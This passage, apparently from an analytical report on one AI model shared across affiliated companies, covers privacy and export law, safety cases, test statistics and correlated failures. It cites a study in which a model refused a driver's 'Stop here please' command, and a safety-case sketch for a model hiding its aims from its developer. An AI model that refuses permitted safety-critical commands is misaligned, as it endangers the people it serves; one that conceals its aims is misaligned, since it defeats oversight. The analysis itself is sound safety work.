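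Albert Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a US privacy group, told Mathews that car data are very hard to anonymise irreversibly. Tesla's September 2026 Connectors feature must make it harder still, because an assistant that reads a driver's inbox will process the driver's name. It will also process messages from people who never agreed to deal with Grok, which is one of the Irish regulator's concerns about AI agents. But Tesla's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch privacy authority would normally lead on Tesla, while the Irish one leads on X.

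If the anonymisation does work, xAI cannot link conversations to cars. If xAI discovered that Grok had given 40 drivers dangerous advice about towing, it could not warn them. Tesla could solve this by keeping a key that matches conversation numbers to vehicles and never giving it to xAI, although the key would itself be personal data.

Other vehicle data have patchier protection. The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives the owner rights over the crash recorder's data but doesn't cover conversations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead drivers, and it has imposed a five-year ban on General Motors giving consumer reporting agencies data on where and how people drive. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required a carmaker to have a contract with the user even to use the car's non-personal data. A carmaker therefore can't pass battery readings to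 a sister company merely because the readings don't identify anyone.

### Patient records and brain signals

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It doesn't cover a company merely because it makes medical devices. But if the pump maker in the example stores nurses' instructions on behalf of home-care agencies, it probably counts as their "business associate". Its contracts with the agencies then limit what it can do with the records, and almost certainly wouldn't let it use them to train a sister company's model.

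HIPAA allows much more sharing for safety purposes. A provider may give patient information to a company responsible for an FDA-regulated product, without the patient's authorisation, so that the company can track faults, report injuries or organise a recall. The pump maker clearly qualifies, but the model developer might not, since it supplies the same model to a social network and may have no FDA responsibilities.

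When HIPAA doesn't apply, FTC rules and state laws may still apply. Many state privacy laws don't treat a transfer to an affiliate as a sale of data, which makes sharing within a group easier. For health data outside HIPAA, however, Washington State's My Health My Data Act counts disclosure to an affiliate as sharing, which requires separate consent unless it is necessary for something the person asked for. Companies must also name those affiliates in their privacy policies.

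Since 2024, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have added neural data to their privacy laws. California covers information from measuring a person's nervous system and lets people limit how companies use it. Colorado requires consent, but only for data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. There is no public evidence that Neuralink sends brain signals to xAI. The conversations that Bradford Smith's chat app passed to Grok were probably not neural data under these laws, though a record of the replies he chose with his implant might be.

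### Rocket data and other companies' secrets

US export controls restrict who may see technical data about rockets, even when companies share an owner. Showing controlled data to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as an export unless that person has permanent residence or another protected status. SpaceX told investors that it needs government permission to release controlled technology even to its own foreign employees. The same restriction would apply to foreign engineers at xAI or Tesla.

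This could complicate an announced plan for Grok. In August 2026 Musk told investors that training for Grok 5, due by the end of the year, would include "all the data that SpaceX has ever produced", according to the call transcript from SpaceX (2026). He thought this would make Grok by far the best engineer. His prepared remarks mentioned no exception for controlled data, and it is unclear whether the training has taken place. If the training set included controlled drawings, xAI would have to keep it away from some of its own staff. Users abroad might also get the model to reproduce the drawings. It would be safer to train a separate model on them for authorised engineers than to include them in the training of a model that drivers and X users also use.

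Other companies' secrets need similar care. The illustrative maintenance company works from manuals that belong to aircraft manufacturers, and its licence probably doesn't let a sister company train a model on them. A group can also lose legal protection for its own trade secrets if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep them secret. SpaceX's policy is to sign confidentiality agreements with outside parties, but it warns that it may not have one with everyone who needs one. Sister companies could easily forget to sign one when they share data informally.

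Safety reports rarely need these secrets. A mechanic can report that the model dropped a "not" from a torque instruction without attaching the manual.

### Sharing between two listed companies

Tesla and SpaceX are both listed, so news of a serious Grok fault could be inside information about either company. US law allows xAI to warn Tesla, but people who know of the fault can't trade on it before it becomes public. Tesla would also have to avoid trading its SpaceX shares. Under Regulation FD, a company that tells important news to a shareholder who may trade on it must generally tell everyone, unless the shareholder has agreed to keep the news confidential. A standing confidentiality agreement between the companies would meet that exception. Without one, a cautious lawyer could delay an urgent warning until an agreement was drafted.

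The merger talks made this more delicate. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September listed a possible combination with Tesla among its uncertainties. News of a serious fault in Grok during price talks could have lowered SpaceX's value, so SpaceX had a reason to delay telling Tesla. There is no sign that it did delay, and Tesla's negotiators would have wanted to know about such faults anyway.

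The limits that competition law places on sharing between companies depend heavily on who owns them. In *Copperweld* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire, because they are one enterprise. Lower courts have generally extended this rule to two subsidiaries of the same parent, and EU law is much the same. xAI and X can therefore exchange prices and product plans without breaking the rules on agreements between companies.

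Tesla and xAI have different shareholders, so courts would probably treat them as independent companies. They could break antitrust law by exchanging prices, plans or salaries in a market where they compete, such as the one for AI engineers. A fault notice, such as a warning that a model drops the word "not", contains no such information. The risk grows if xAI also sells Grok to a rival carmaker, because that carmaker's fault reports could reveal its upcoming products to Tesla. xAI would need to remove the rival's name and product details before passing a warning to Tesla.

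The limits on sharing could change if an authority decided that Musk controls both companies in practice. The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has 'decisive influence' over X* (2026) reports that the regulator applied this term, which is also a test in EU competition law, to his role at X. That case concerns how X handles complaints and doesn't involve Tesla. A similar finding about Tesla would make it easier for the companies to share commercial information, but could also expose them to fines as a single business.

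Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Alphabet needs users' consent before it combines personal data from Google Search with data from its other services, even if it fully owns them. This rule does not apply to X, because the European Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate it as a gatekeeper.

### The pump maker's warning

Suppose the illustrative group's faulty update arrives on a Thursday night, and its pumps in the United States display 10,000 long instructions a day. By Monday morning they have displayed about 30,000. A nurse complains about one, and an engineer who compares the logs with the nurses' original texts finds three instructions from which the word "not" is missing. The developer is a wholly owned sister company, but suppose the carmaker is separately listed, like Tesla.

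The engineer's first job is to describe the fault without using patient data. She invents instructions of the same length and structure as the three that failed. Since the fault occurs one time in 10,000, the developer may have to run them many times, but 30,000 runs, a small task for a company that runs a frontier model, give it a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error.

| Recipient | What the pump maker can send | How fast |
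|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model version, system prompt, settings, the error count and the invented instructions | Monday |
| Developer, if the invented instructions don't reproduce the fault | Supervised access to the three records, or copies without identifying details, if the agencies' contracts allow it | A few days, or longer if the contracts need changing |
| Carmaker | A one-page notice giving the version, the fault, its approximate rate and advice to test or switch off; no patient data | Monday with a standing confidentiality agreement, perhaps a week without one |
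| FDA | The original and altered texts, dates, pump serial numbers and any injury, with a code in place of the patient's name | A phone call on Monday, then any mandatory report by its deadline |

The maintenance company and the platform can have the carmaker's notice too. None of them needs to know that a patient was involved.

A hurried engineer could easily copy all 30,000 instructions, with patients' names, into a folder that the developer's staff also use to collect training data, and somebody could just as easily include them in the next training run. The pump maker would probably have broken its contracts with the agencies, and deleting the folder wouldn't remove the names from the model's weights. The developer might have to retrain that version from an earlier copy.

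The pump maker's lawyers might see the words "patient logs" and hold everything back for three weeks. At about five faulty instructions a day, the group would issue roughly 105 more in that time, some of them to mechanics and drivers. No privacy law would require this delay, because the one-page notice contains no personal data. The lawyers' caution is understandable, since they would be responsible for a leak of patient records but not for a faulty task card at another company.

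Neither xAI nor Tesla has published a procedure for warning the other of faults in Grok. They may have a private one, and because Musk runs both companies, someone could also phone him with a warning. But a regulator can't inspect a phone call afterwards, and the engineer who finds the fault may not be able to contact him directly.

### Sharing faults without sharing records

De-identified failure reports are the easiest remedy. Under HIPAA, a company can produce them by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing the identifiers is quick, but they include device serial numbers and all dates more precise than the year, and an engineer needs the date to connect a failure to an update. The pump maker could replace the date with the model's version number if the developer tells it which version produced each answer.

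Removing identifiers may not be enough under the GDPR, because data is still personal if anyone could reasonably identify the person. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that this can depend on who holds the data. Data is therefore harder to anonymize for a sister company than for an unrelated one. An outside developer that receives a note about a patient with a rare disease in a small town may have nothing to match it with, but a group that owns a social network may have the patient's own posts about the illness.

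Fine-tuning a separate copy for each company keeps sensitive training data out of the shared model. The pump maker could train its copy on nurses' instructions, and a rocket company could train its own on drawings. Each copy may memorise some of its training data, so the company has to guard the copy as carefully as the data itself. The copies also become less alike as the developer updates the shared weights, so a fault in one is weaker evidence that the others have it.

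In a secure test environment, the pump maker runs each new version of the model against real instructions on servers it controls, and returns only the scores and the type of any error. If all four companies did this, they would be as likely to catch the fault before release as if they had pooled their records. The developer would have to trust the companies with its weights, or with a protected connection to them, and smaller companies might struggle to pay for the servers and staff. Scores also reveal less than examples do. A developer that learns only of "one reversed instruction in 7,500" knows that something is wrong, but may still need an invented example to find out why.

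A short agreement would help the pump maker more on Monday morning than any of this technology. It would set out the one-page notice, name the people at each company who receive it, and cover confidentiality and share trading in advance. It should also let the engineer who finds a fault send the notice without approval from the developer or the shared owner.

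## How to build safety cases on a shared model

The pump maker can send its one-page notice only after patients have read faulty instructions. Before release, someone should have had to show in a safety case that the model was fit for the job. A group that shares one model will be tempted to have every sister company rely on a single safety case written by the developer.

### Claim, argument and evidence

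*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the screen will not tell a patient to restart the pump against the nurse's instructions". Evidence includes test results and service records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

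Suppose the pump maker has run 30,000 test instructions through the model and found no reversed meanings. To make a claim about patient safety from this result, it has to argue that the test instructions resemble the ones nurses write, that the pumps run the version it tested, and that any remaining error rate is acceptable given the harm a wrong restart can do. A reviewer who accepts every test result could still reject the case because all the instructions came from one hospital.

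*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that the British defence standard ties each safety case to a particular use in a particular setting. The illustrative group would therefore need four safety cases for its one model.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways did the same after their own disasters. Under this approach the regulator sets the goal, and the company, which knows its plant better, shows how it meets it.

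The company also wants approval, so it has a reason to write a persuasive document instead of looking for faults. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but accept that they can turn into paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation. Common ownership probably makes the paperwork problem worse, because the engineers best placed to challenge the developer's safety case are employees of its sister companies.

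### The developer's case and the product's case

Frontier developers became interested in safety cases in about 2024. *Safety Cases*, published that year, describes sixteen arguments a developer could use. One is that the developer monitors the model closely enough to catch dangerous behaviour. The paper rates each argument on whether a developer could make it soon, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three.

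A developer's safety case usually claims that the model will not cause or enable a catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives one definition of catastrophe, which requires thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The pump maker needs to show something much narrower, that this text on this screen is safe enough for patients at home. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the developer's concern "upstream" safety and the product maker's "downstream" safety.

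Neither case implies the other. Even if the developer proved that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the model could still drop a "not" from one long instruction in 10,000. The developer might even exclude the pump from its case explicitly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a developer could exclude. Conversely, a perfect filter on the pump's screen would protect every patient, but it would not limit what a stranger could get from the same model through a chat app.

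The two aims can also conflict. Developers train models to refuse some requests so that people can't misuse them. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of voice control for cars in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, apologised and refused when a driver said "Stop here please". An unnecessary refusal is usually harmless in a chat window, but it is dangerous when a driver needs the car to stop.

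In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticize frontier developers for adopting the name "safety case" but leaving out much of the method. Engineers traditionally start with a list of hazards and follow the system from design to retirement. Developers' cases mostly concern the finished model, which they call safe because tests found no serious enough problems. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because of how it was designed, not only because it passed flight tests.

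That comparison is a little unfair to developers, because they don't design a model's behaviour line by line and much of their evidence has to come from testing. But they do choose the training data, how to correct the model and when to stop. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case that includes such choices for two hazards: help with weapons, and a model that hides its real aims from its developer. Only the developer can supply the history of these choices. The pump maker would still have to ask for it, but being affiliated with the developer should help.

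### Existing ways to reuse a component

Manufacturers have reused parts across approvals for decades, so that nobody has to examine the same operating system from scratch for every aircraft. Each industry has its own procedure for this.

In aviation, the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) sets out an optional process for suppliers, and the FAA still lists it as active. It was written for DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard for airborne software. For each DO-178B objective, the supplier states whether its work satisfies the objective fully, partly or not at all, what assumptions this depends on, and what the user still has to do. The supplier also hands over the requirements, design, code, test results and a list of known problems. It may put the code in escrow, but the FAA must be able to read it.

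The aircraft or equipment maker then has to confirm every assumption, finish the remaining objectives and work out how each known problem could affect its own system. The maker gets no credit for an objective that depends on a false assumption. Once the FAA has certified a product containing the component, it writes the supplier an acceptance letter that later users can rely on. The letter no longer applies if the supplier changes the component, and several projects can share the credit only if they all use the same configuration.

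A frontier model can't meet these terms. It has no complete set of requirements that anyone could trace to its weights, and a developer that updates it every few weeks would keep losing the letter. But the administrative rules would suit a shared model well. The supplier must keep a list of every company that uses the component, and all of them must share reports of problems in service. The list covers only aviation, but it is much like the one missing from laws on frontier models.

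**Cars.** ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part made before anyone knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about what a future car will require and supplies evidence that the part is safe if they are true. According to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, the carmaker must then check the assumptions and the part's specification against the real car, verify that the part runs correctly on the car's hardware, and test it there.

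This approach looks promising for a general-purpose model, which a developer always builds without knowing all its uses, but the specification is a problem. Electronic Design calls for a test suite that completely checks that the software behaves the same after integration as before. A new system prompt alone can change how a model behaves, and no test suite can cover everything a driver might say. McDermid and colleagues also find this approach hard to apply to frontier models.

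In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in vehicles. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains that AI poses risks not fully covered by ISO 26262 or by ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but not well enough. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 applies when AI adds to the risk of a safety-critical function. A carmaker could therefore classify a voice assistant as a convenience feature and not apply the specification to it.

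**Medical devices.** IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a category for "software of unknown provenance", which LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304* describes as existing software without adequate records of its development. The supplier does not have to provide anything special. According to the trade site MedDeviceGuide, the device maker must name each such item and its version, specify what it has to do in the device, and review its known faults.

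This route comes closest to working for a frontier model because it doesn't depend on a complete specification from the developer. The pump maker writes its own short specification, such as "the rewritten text keeps every prohibition in the nurse's text". It then has to prove that the model meets that specification, which is the hard part. The review of known faults also needs the developer's help. Ordinary software often comes with a public list of bugs, but a developer may not know that its model drops words until a customer discovers it.

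The FDA's *Device Master Files* describes a separate procedure that lets a supplier send the agency confidential information in a master file and authorise a device maker to refer to it without seeing it. The eCFR's legal definition of a master file is broad enough to cover a component. The file can include study data. Once the FDA has approved a device that relies on the file, the supplier can't withdraw its permission. The FDA tells suppliers to notify their clients before changing the product.

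A master file could give the FDA the developer's test records, where otherwise it sees mainly what the pump maker keeps. The FDA sets no specific content requirements for master files, so a frontier developer could start one now. But putting evidence in a master file doesn't make it stronger. The pump maker would also be relying on assumptions in the file that it may not be able to read, which would be strange for two companies with the same parent.

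All these procedures leave some work that only the user can do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, add that the way developers build general-purpose models can be too complex for established assurance methods, a particular problem for engineers who buy a closed model.

### Modules and assumptions of use

In a modular safety case, each company argues the part it has the knowledge to support. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how this could work in a factory with mobile robots. A supplier claims that its component reliably reports whether a worker is in a certain area. The robot maker uses that claim to argue that its fleet is safe for its intended use. The factory's operator then argues that the fleet is safe in that particular factory.

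Assumptions of use connect the modules. These are conditions that the supplier relies on and the user must make true, for example that nobody leaves a pallet in front of the sensor. If somebody does, the worker can get hurt even if the supplier's claim is correct.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) says the benefit is that companies can reuse a module without further checking as long as its assumptions stay the same. Even a small product change can make further checking necessary. Suppose that early in 2026 xAI had written a module for Tesla's voice assistant, which assumed that all the text Grok processed came from the driver, Tesla or xAI. When Tesla connected the assistant to drivers' inboxes that September, emails from strangers would have made the assumption false, even if nobody had changed the model's weights. No public document shows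 that xAI has written such a module or told Tesla which conditions it relies on.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), which deals with security, notes that two products built on the same model can share assumptions about how the developer made it, provided somebody checks that the reasons for those assumptions are still valid. For example, the assumption that nobody tampered with the training data is either true for both the pump and the car or false for both. The consequences of tampering would differ between the two products, so each company has to work those out for itself.

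Habli and colleagues propose a modular safety case that would suit a group of affiliated companies. One module covers the general-purpose model, another covers any model trained for a specific purpose, and a third covers the whole system in its surroundings, with an ethical argument about the trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy. The illustrative group could write the first module once but would need four versions of the third.

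### The illustrative group's safety case

Suppose the developer writes the following module for version 7 of its model.

*Claim:* version 7 is safe enough to rewrite English instructions that people will act on.

The argument is that the model reverses the meaning of at most one long instruction in 10,000, and that a person catches most of those reversals before they can hurt anyone.

The evidence consists of 30,000 test instructions with no reversals and a trial in which trained checkers caught 95% of the errors the developer had planted.

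*Assumptions of use:*

- The product runs version 7.
- Its instructions resemble those in the test, which were complete written sentences of up to 400 words.
- The system prompt doesn't ask for very short answers.
- A person checks each instruction against the original before anyone acts on it.

The overnight update breaks the first assumption in all four products at once. Even if the companies could stay on version 7, the other three assumptions would still give different results.

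| Assumption | Aircraft task cards | Car assistant | Infusion pump | Moderation of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions resemble the test | Yes, manuals use full, standard sentences | No, drivers speak in fragments over road noise | Partly, nurses abbreviate | No, the moderation policy runs to many pages |
| No request for very short answers | Yes | No, spoken answers have to be brief | Depends on the size of the screen | Yes |
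| A person checks each instruction | Yes, if the company pays for checkers | No | Only if a nurse approves the text in advance | No |

In the maintenance company, a checker who understands the manufacturer's manual can compare each card with it before the shift starts, and can hold a card back while the aircraft stays in the hangar. If the checkers do as well as they did in the trial, a reversed card will get through about once every 400 days instead of once every 20. They may well do worse, because planted errors keep people alert in a trial, while a checker doing routine work might go weeks without seeing an error.

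A driver who asks how to tow the car has no comparable protection. The driver is asking to avoid getting the manual out of the glove compartment, and nobody else hears the answer before the driver acts on it. If the assistant gives 20,000 long answers a day, two of them will be reversed. The carmaker could have it add "please check your owner's manual", but few stranded drivers would do it, so the sentence doesn't make the assumption true.

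Whether the developer's module supports the pump depends on when the model writes the text. If the model rewrites the nurse's instructions once, the nurse can read the result, approve it and store it in the pump. If the model writes new text after an alarm at three in the morning, only the patient is there to check it. The module supports only the first design, although both use the same weights and screen.

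The platform can't have a person check every decision, and it may not need to, because a moderator can restore a post that the model wrongly removed. It could base its case on appeals and on a daily sample that staff review. That would be a different argument and would need its own evidence. It would also be weak for urgent posts, since restoring a report of a planned attack two days later doesn't help much.

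The maintenance company can therefore use the developer's module almost as written, and the pump maker can use it after a design choice. The carmaker needs a different argument. If the group is rushed, all four companies might attach the same document to their files, and each regulator would see only its own copy.

### What 30,000 clean tests can support

The figure of one in 10,000 comes from a simple calculation. If the model fails independently with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

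(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 30,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests don't show that.

A single reversed instruction in 30,000 weakens the result considerably, raising the limit to about one in 6,300. The developer may correct the model and rerun the same 30,000 instructions, but a clean result would be weaker evidence because the developer has tuned the model to pass that test.

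The limit also applies only to the conditions that the developer sampled. Suppose each of the four companies supplied 7,500 of the instructions. For a random mixture of all four kinds of work, the clean run supports a limit of one in 10,000. For nurses' instructions alone, it supports a limit of only 3/7,500, or one in 2,500, because the model could be worse with nurses' abbreviations than with aircraft manuals. Pooling tests makes it more likely that somebody will catch a fault that affects everyone, but it doesn't let each company claim the pooled limit for its own work.

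Trials can also easily lose their independence. A developer short of real examples might take 300 instructions and use software to generate 100 variations of each. If the variations tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and the limit is closer to one in 100.

McDermid and colleagues give a typical target for critical systems of at most one failure per million operations or hours. To support that figure, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. At 10,000 instructions a day, the pumps in the United States would take 300 days to display that many. Someone would also have to compare each result with the nurse's text, and the model would probably change several times before they finished. Aviation's convention for catastrophic failures, less than one in a billion flight hours, is a thousand times stricter.

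A company that needs such low rates has to find some of its evidence elsewhere, usually in the design of the product around the model.

### Recent research on cars, aircraft and devices

The voice-control experiment by Feakins and colleagues, one of whom works for Jaguar Land Rover, is the most direct test so far of whether a general-purpose model can support a vehicle's safety case. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's speech, interprets it with a language model, and turns the result into a command to the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models on a laptop, not in a moving car.

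GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, taking 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command. A car at 110 km/h travels about 55 metres in that time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, once took 105 seconds, during which the same car would travel more than three kilometres. In another run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" came out empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a left lane change.

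Feakins and colleagues also compared the models' choices with a simple set of keyword rules and found 57 to 70 per cent agreement. Agreement with these rules is a poor measure of correctness, because the rules themselves turn "Please speed up" into a lane change. As the researchers acknowledge, thirty commands are far too few to estimate how often the models fail, and developers have since released newer versions of all four models. The experiment does show that such failures are possible even in a quiet room.

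They then tried to write the safety case for a single hazard, delayed steering, which they divided into delays caused by slow answers and delays caused by a model that doesn't do what the driver intends. They couldn't complete either half. For the second, they could not say how a safety monitor would work, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers monitors in only a few short sections. Tesla's assistant isn't known to steer anything, so their result doesn't count against Grok as Tesla uses it now, but it would matter a great deal if Tesla let the assistant request manoeuvres.

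*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers reusable pieces of argument for models that drive directly from camera images and language. Aviation research focuses on what authorities might accept soon. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of certification, but only for functions that can do little harm.

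Medical examples mostly involve models built for one purpose. Habli and colleagues discuss a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The developers turn a clinical hazard, such as giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high, into a penalty in training. The safety case can then link the clinical hazard to how the model was trained. A frontier developer can't do this for every hazard in every product, because it doesn't know what those hazards are. A sister company could at least tell it about the few that matter most.

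Much of the newest work concerns models that keep changing. Lee and colleagues point out that a product's owner may not control updates to the model inside it, and so may be unable to freeze the system it assessed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a certificate based on a single snapshot before release is a poor fit for such systems, and proposes that the product record whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold. For example, the pump could log whether a nurse approved each text and which version of the model wrote it.

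Parts of this already exist for narrower systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review published in November, describes SMIRK, an experimental automatic braking system with a monitor that detects inputs unlike those it was trained on. The review also covers software pipelines in which a change in operating conditions triggers a new safety evaluation. Monitoring SMIRK is manageable because the system looks only for pedestrians. It is much less clear what counts as an unusual input for a model that can discuss anything.

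Lee and colleagues suggest a registry in which authorities from different sectors could compare verified safety cases and track changes. In the illustrative group, a registry could show the aviation authority that the pump maker relies on the same module. The registry is only a proposal, and their case study involves software for evaluating government tenders, where a mistake causes financial loss rather than deaths.

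### Confining the model behind a simpler component

The pump maker can prove that patients almost never see text in which the model has dropped a "not", without having to prove that the model almost never drops one. It could write a short, conventional program that counts words such as "not", "never" and "unless" in the nurse's text and in the model's. If the counts differ, the screen shows the nurse's original. Engineers can specify this program completely, trace every requirement to its code and test it like any other software in the pump.

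The numbers then become much easier. A patient sees a reversed instruction only if the model drops a word and the checker misses it, so the two rates multiply:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

By the same 3/*n* rule, the pump maker can support the claim that the checker misses at most one fault in 100 by planting 300 faults and showing that it catches them all. Those 300 tests and the 30,000 clean tests add up to about 1 per cent of the three million that the model would need without the checker. Each limit has 95 per cent confidence, so the pump maker can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold. The planted faults must also resemble the model's real ones, which is harder to guarantee.

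A word counter would miss some dangerous changes. If "Do not restart the pump. Call the nurse" became "Restart the pump. Do not call the nurse", the text would pass because both versions contain one "not". The checker would also miss a wrong dose. The pump maker could add rules for numbers and word order, but every rule makes the program longer and harder to assess.

False alarms also do harm. If the checker rejects 3 per cent of good rewrites, patients see the nurse's original instead of the plainer version 300 times a day. The harm is small here because the original is always available and correct. But a car that ignored 3 per cent of sensible voice commands would annoy its drivers, and the carmaker would soon be under pressure to make the checker less strict.

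A second language model could do the checking and take word order into account. But nobody could specify it completely either, and if it came from the same developer, it might miss the same sentences that the first model gets wrong. A simple checker also carries a shared risk, because if all four companies install the same one, a mistake in it affects them all. The FAA's procedure for reusable software would at least suit a simple checker, which has a fixed version and complete requirements.

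For the car, the best safeguard may be to give the model less to do. It could identify the right paragraph of the owner's manual, and ordinary software could read that paragraph aloud, word for word. The model could then no longer drop a "not", although it might still choose the wrong paragraph. But the driver would have to listen to a full minute on towing instead of a ten-second summary. Ordinary software could also limit the assistant's commands to the car, accepting a new destination and rejecting anything that involves steering or speed.

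According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), simpler models, or another solution altogether, may be more logical than a general-purpose model in many safety-critical settings. The pump maker could have clinicians write and check 40 standard messages, and let the nurse choose among them. That would be far easier to assess than any arrangement with a frontier model. Nurses would lose the plain-language version of instructions for unusual patients, but the screen could show those instructions in the nurse's own words.

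## How one defect or update reaches every company

A simple checker can protect the pump maker's patients, but the other three companies in the illustrative group received the same faulty update on the same night. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they share a component, a defect or an update.

### The beta-factor model

The nuclear industry began to study common-cause failures in the 1970s because they can disable equipment and its backup together. Two cooling pumps are no safer than one if the same wrong setting stops both. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps still the most common way to estimate this risk.

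The model divides each unit's failures into those that affect it alone and those that hit every unit together. The shared fraction is β. If each of two units fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

In an illustrative case, two products each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day. If the failures are independent, β is zero and both products fail on the same day about once in 100 million days, or 270,000 years. If β is 0.1, they fail together about once in 100,000 days, or 270 years. That is a thousand times as often, although neither product is less reliable by itself.

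For four products, the beta-factor model still gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of joint failure, because it assumes that a shared failure makes every unit fail, however many there are. If the four products were independent, a joint failure would be rare enough to ignore.

Engineers usually estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions on topics such as separation and training. The answers give a β of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the part that makes decisions and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that the questions are ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary.

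Those ranges are probably much too low for shared software. Hardware wears out, but software fails when an input triggers a defect that was already there, so identical copies that receive the same input tend to fail together. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) studied a reactor shutdown system with eight identical processors. It estimated a β of 0.43 for a software failure in all eight, and 0.57 for one limited to two processors that share sensors. Less than 1 per cent of software failures would therefore affect only one processor. The estimates rest on engineers' scores, because there is little data on software common-cause failures. If β were 0.43 in the example with two products, both products would fail together about once in 64 years.

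The method suits a shared frontier model even less well. It assumes similar units and a steady failure rate, but the pump and the car receive different inputs, and an update can change the failure rate suddenly. Before the faulty update, neither product drops a "not". Afterwards, pumps that display 10,000 long instructions a day have a 63 per cent chance of at least one such error each day, and a car assistant that gives 20,000 long answers a day has an 86 per cent chance. The chance that both err on the same day rises from zero to about 55 per cent, an increase that a β averaged over several years would hide.

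Besides using β, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires an applicant to analyse each postulated common-cause failure in its digital controls and show that it has adequately addressed the plant's vulnerabilities. The commission sets this requirement in its *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*. The aviation, car, device and media rules don't require a corporate group to do this across its companies.

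### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Nobody has published a β for one frontier model running in several regulated products. The closest evidence comes from studies comparing the errors of related or competing models.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often every system failed the same person, and divided that by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In one experiment, they trained models to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance from US census data. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different people's records. Average accuracy was almost identical between the two groups of models, so a company that tested only accuracy would have missed the difference.

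Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In image tasks, models trained from scratch on a small dataset had the most overlap in their failures, which surprised the researchers. But among models that started from the same pretrained weights, failures overlapped more when the researchers kept those weights fixed than when they fine-tuned all of them. Sister companies that only write their own system prompts also leave the weights fixed, so their failures may overlap more than if each company fine-tuned the model. The comparison is loose because the study tested small models that classified images and text.

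*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

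Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers picked applicants at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. That share was much higher when all the employers used the same model.

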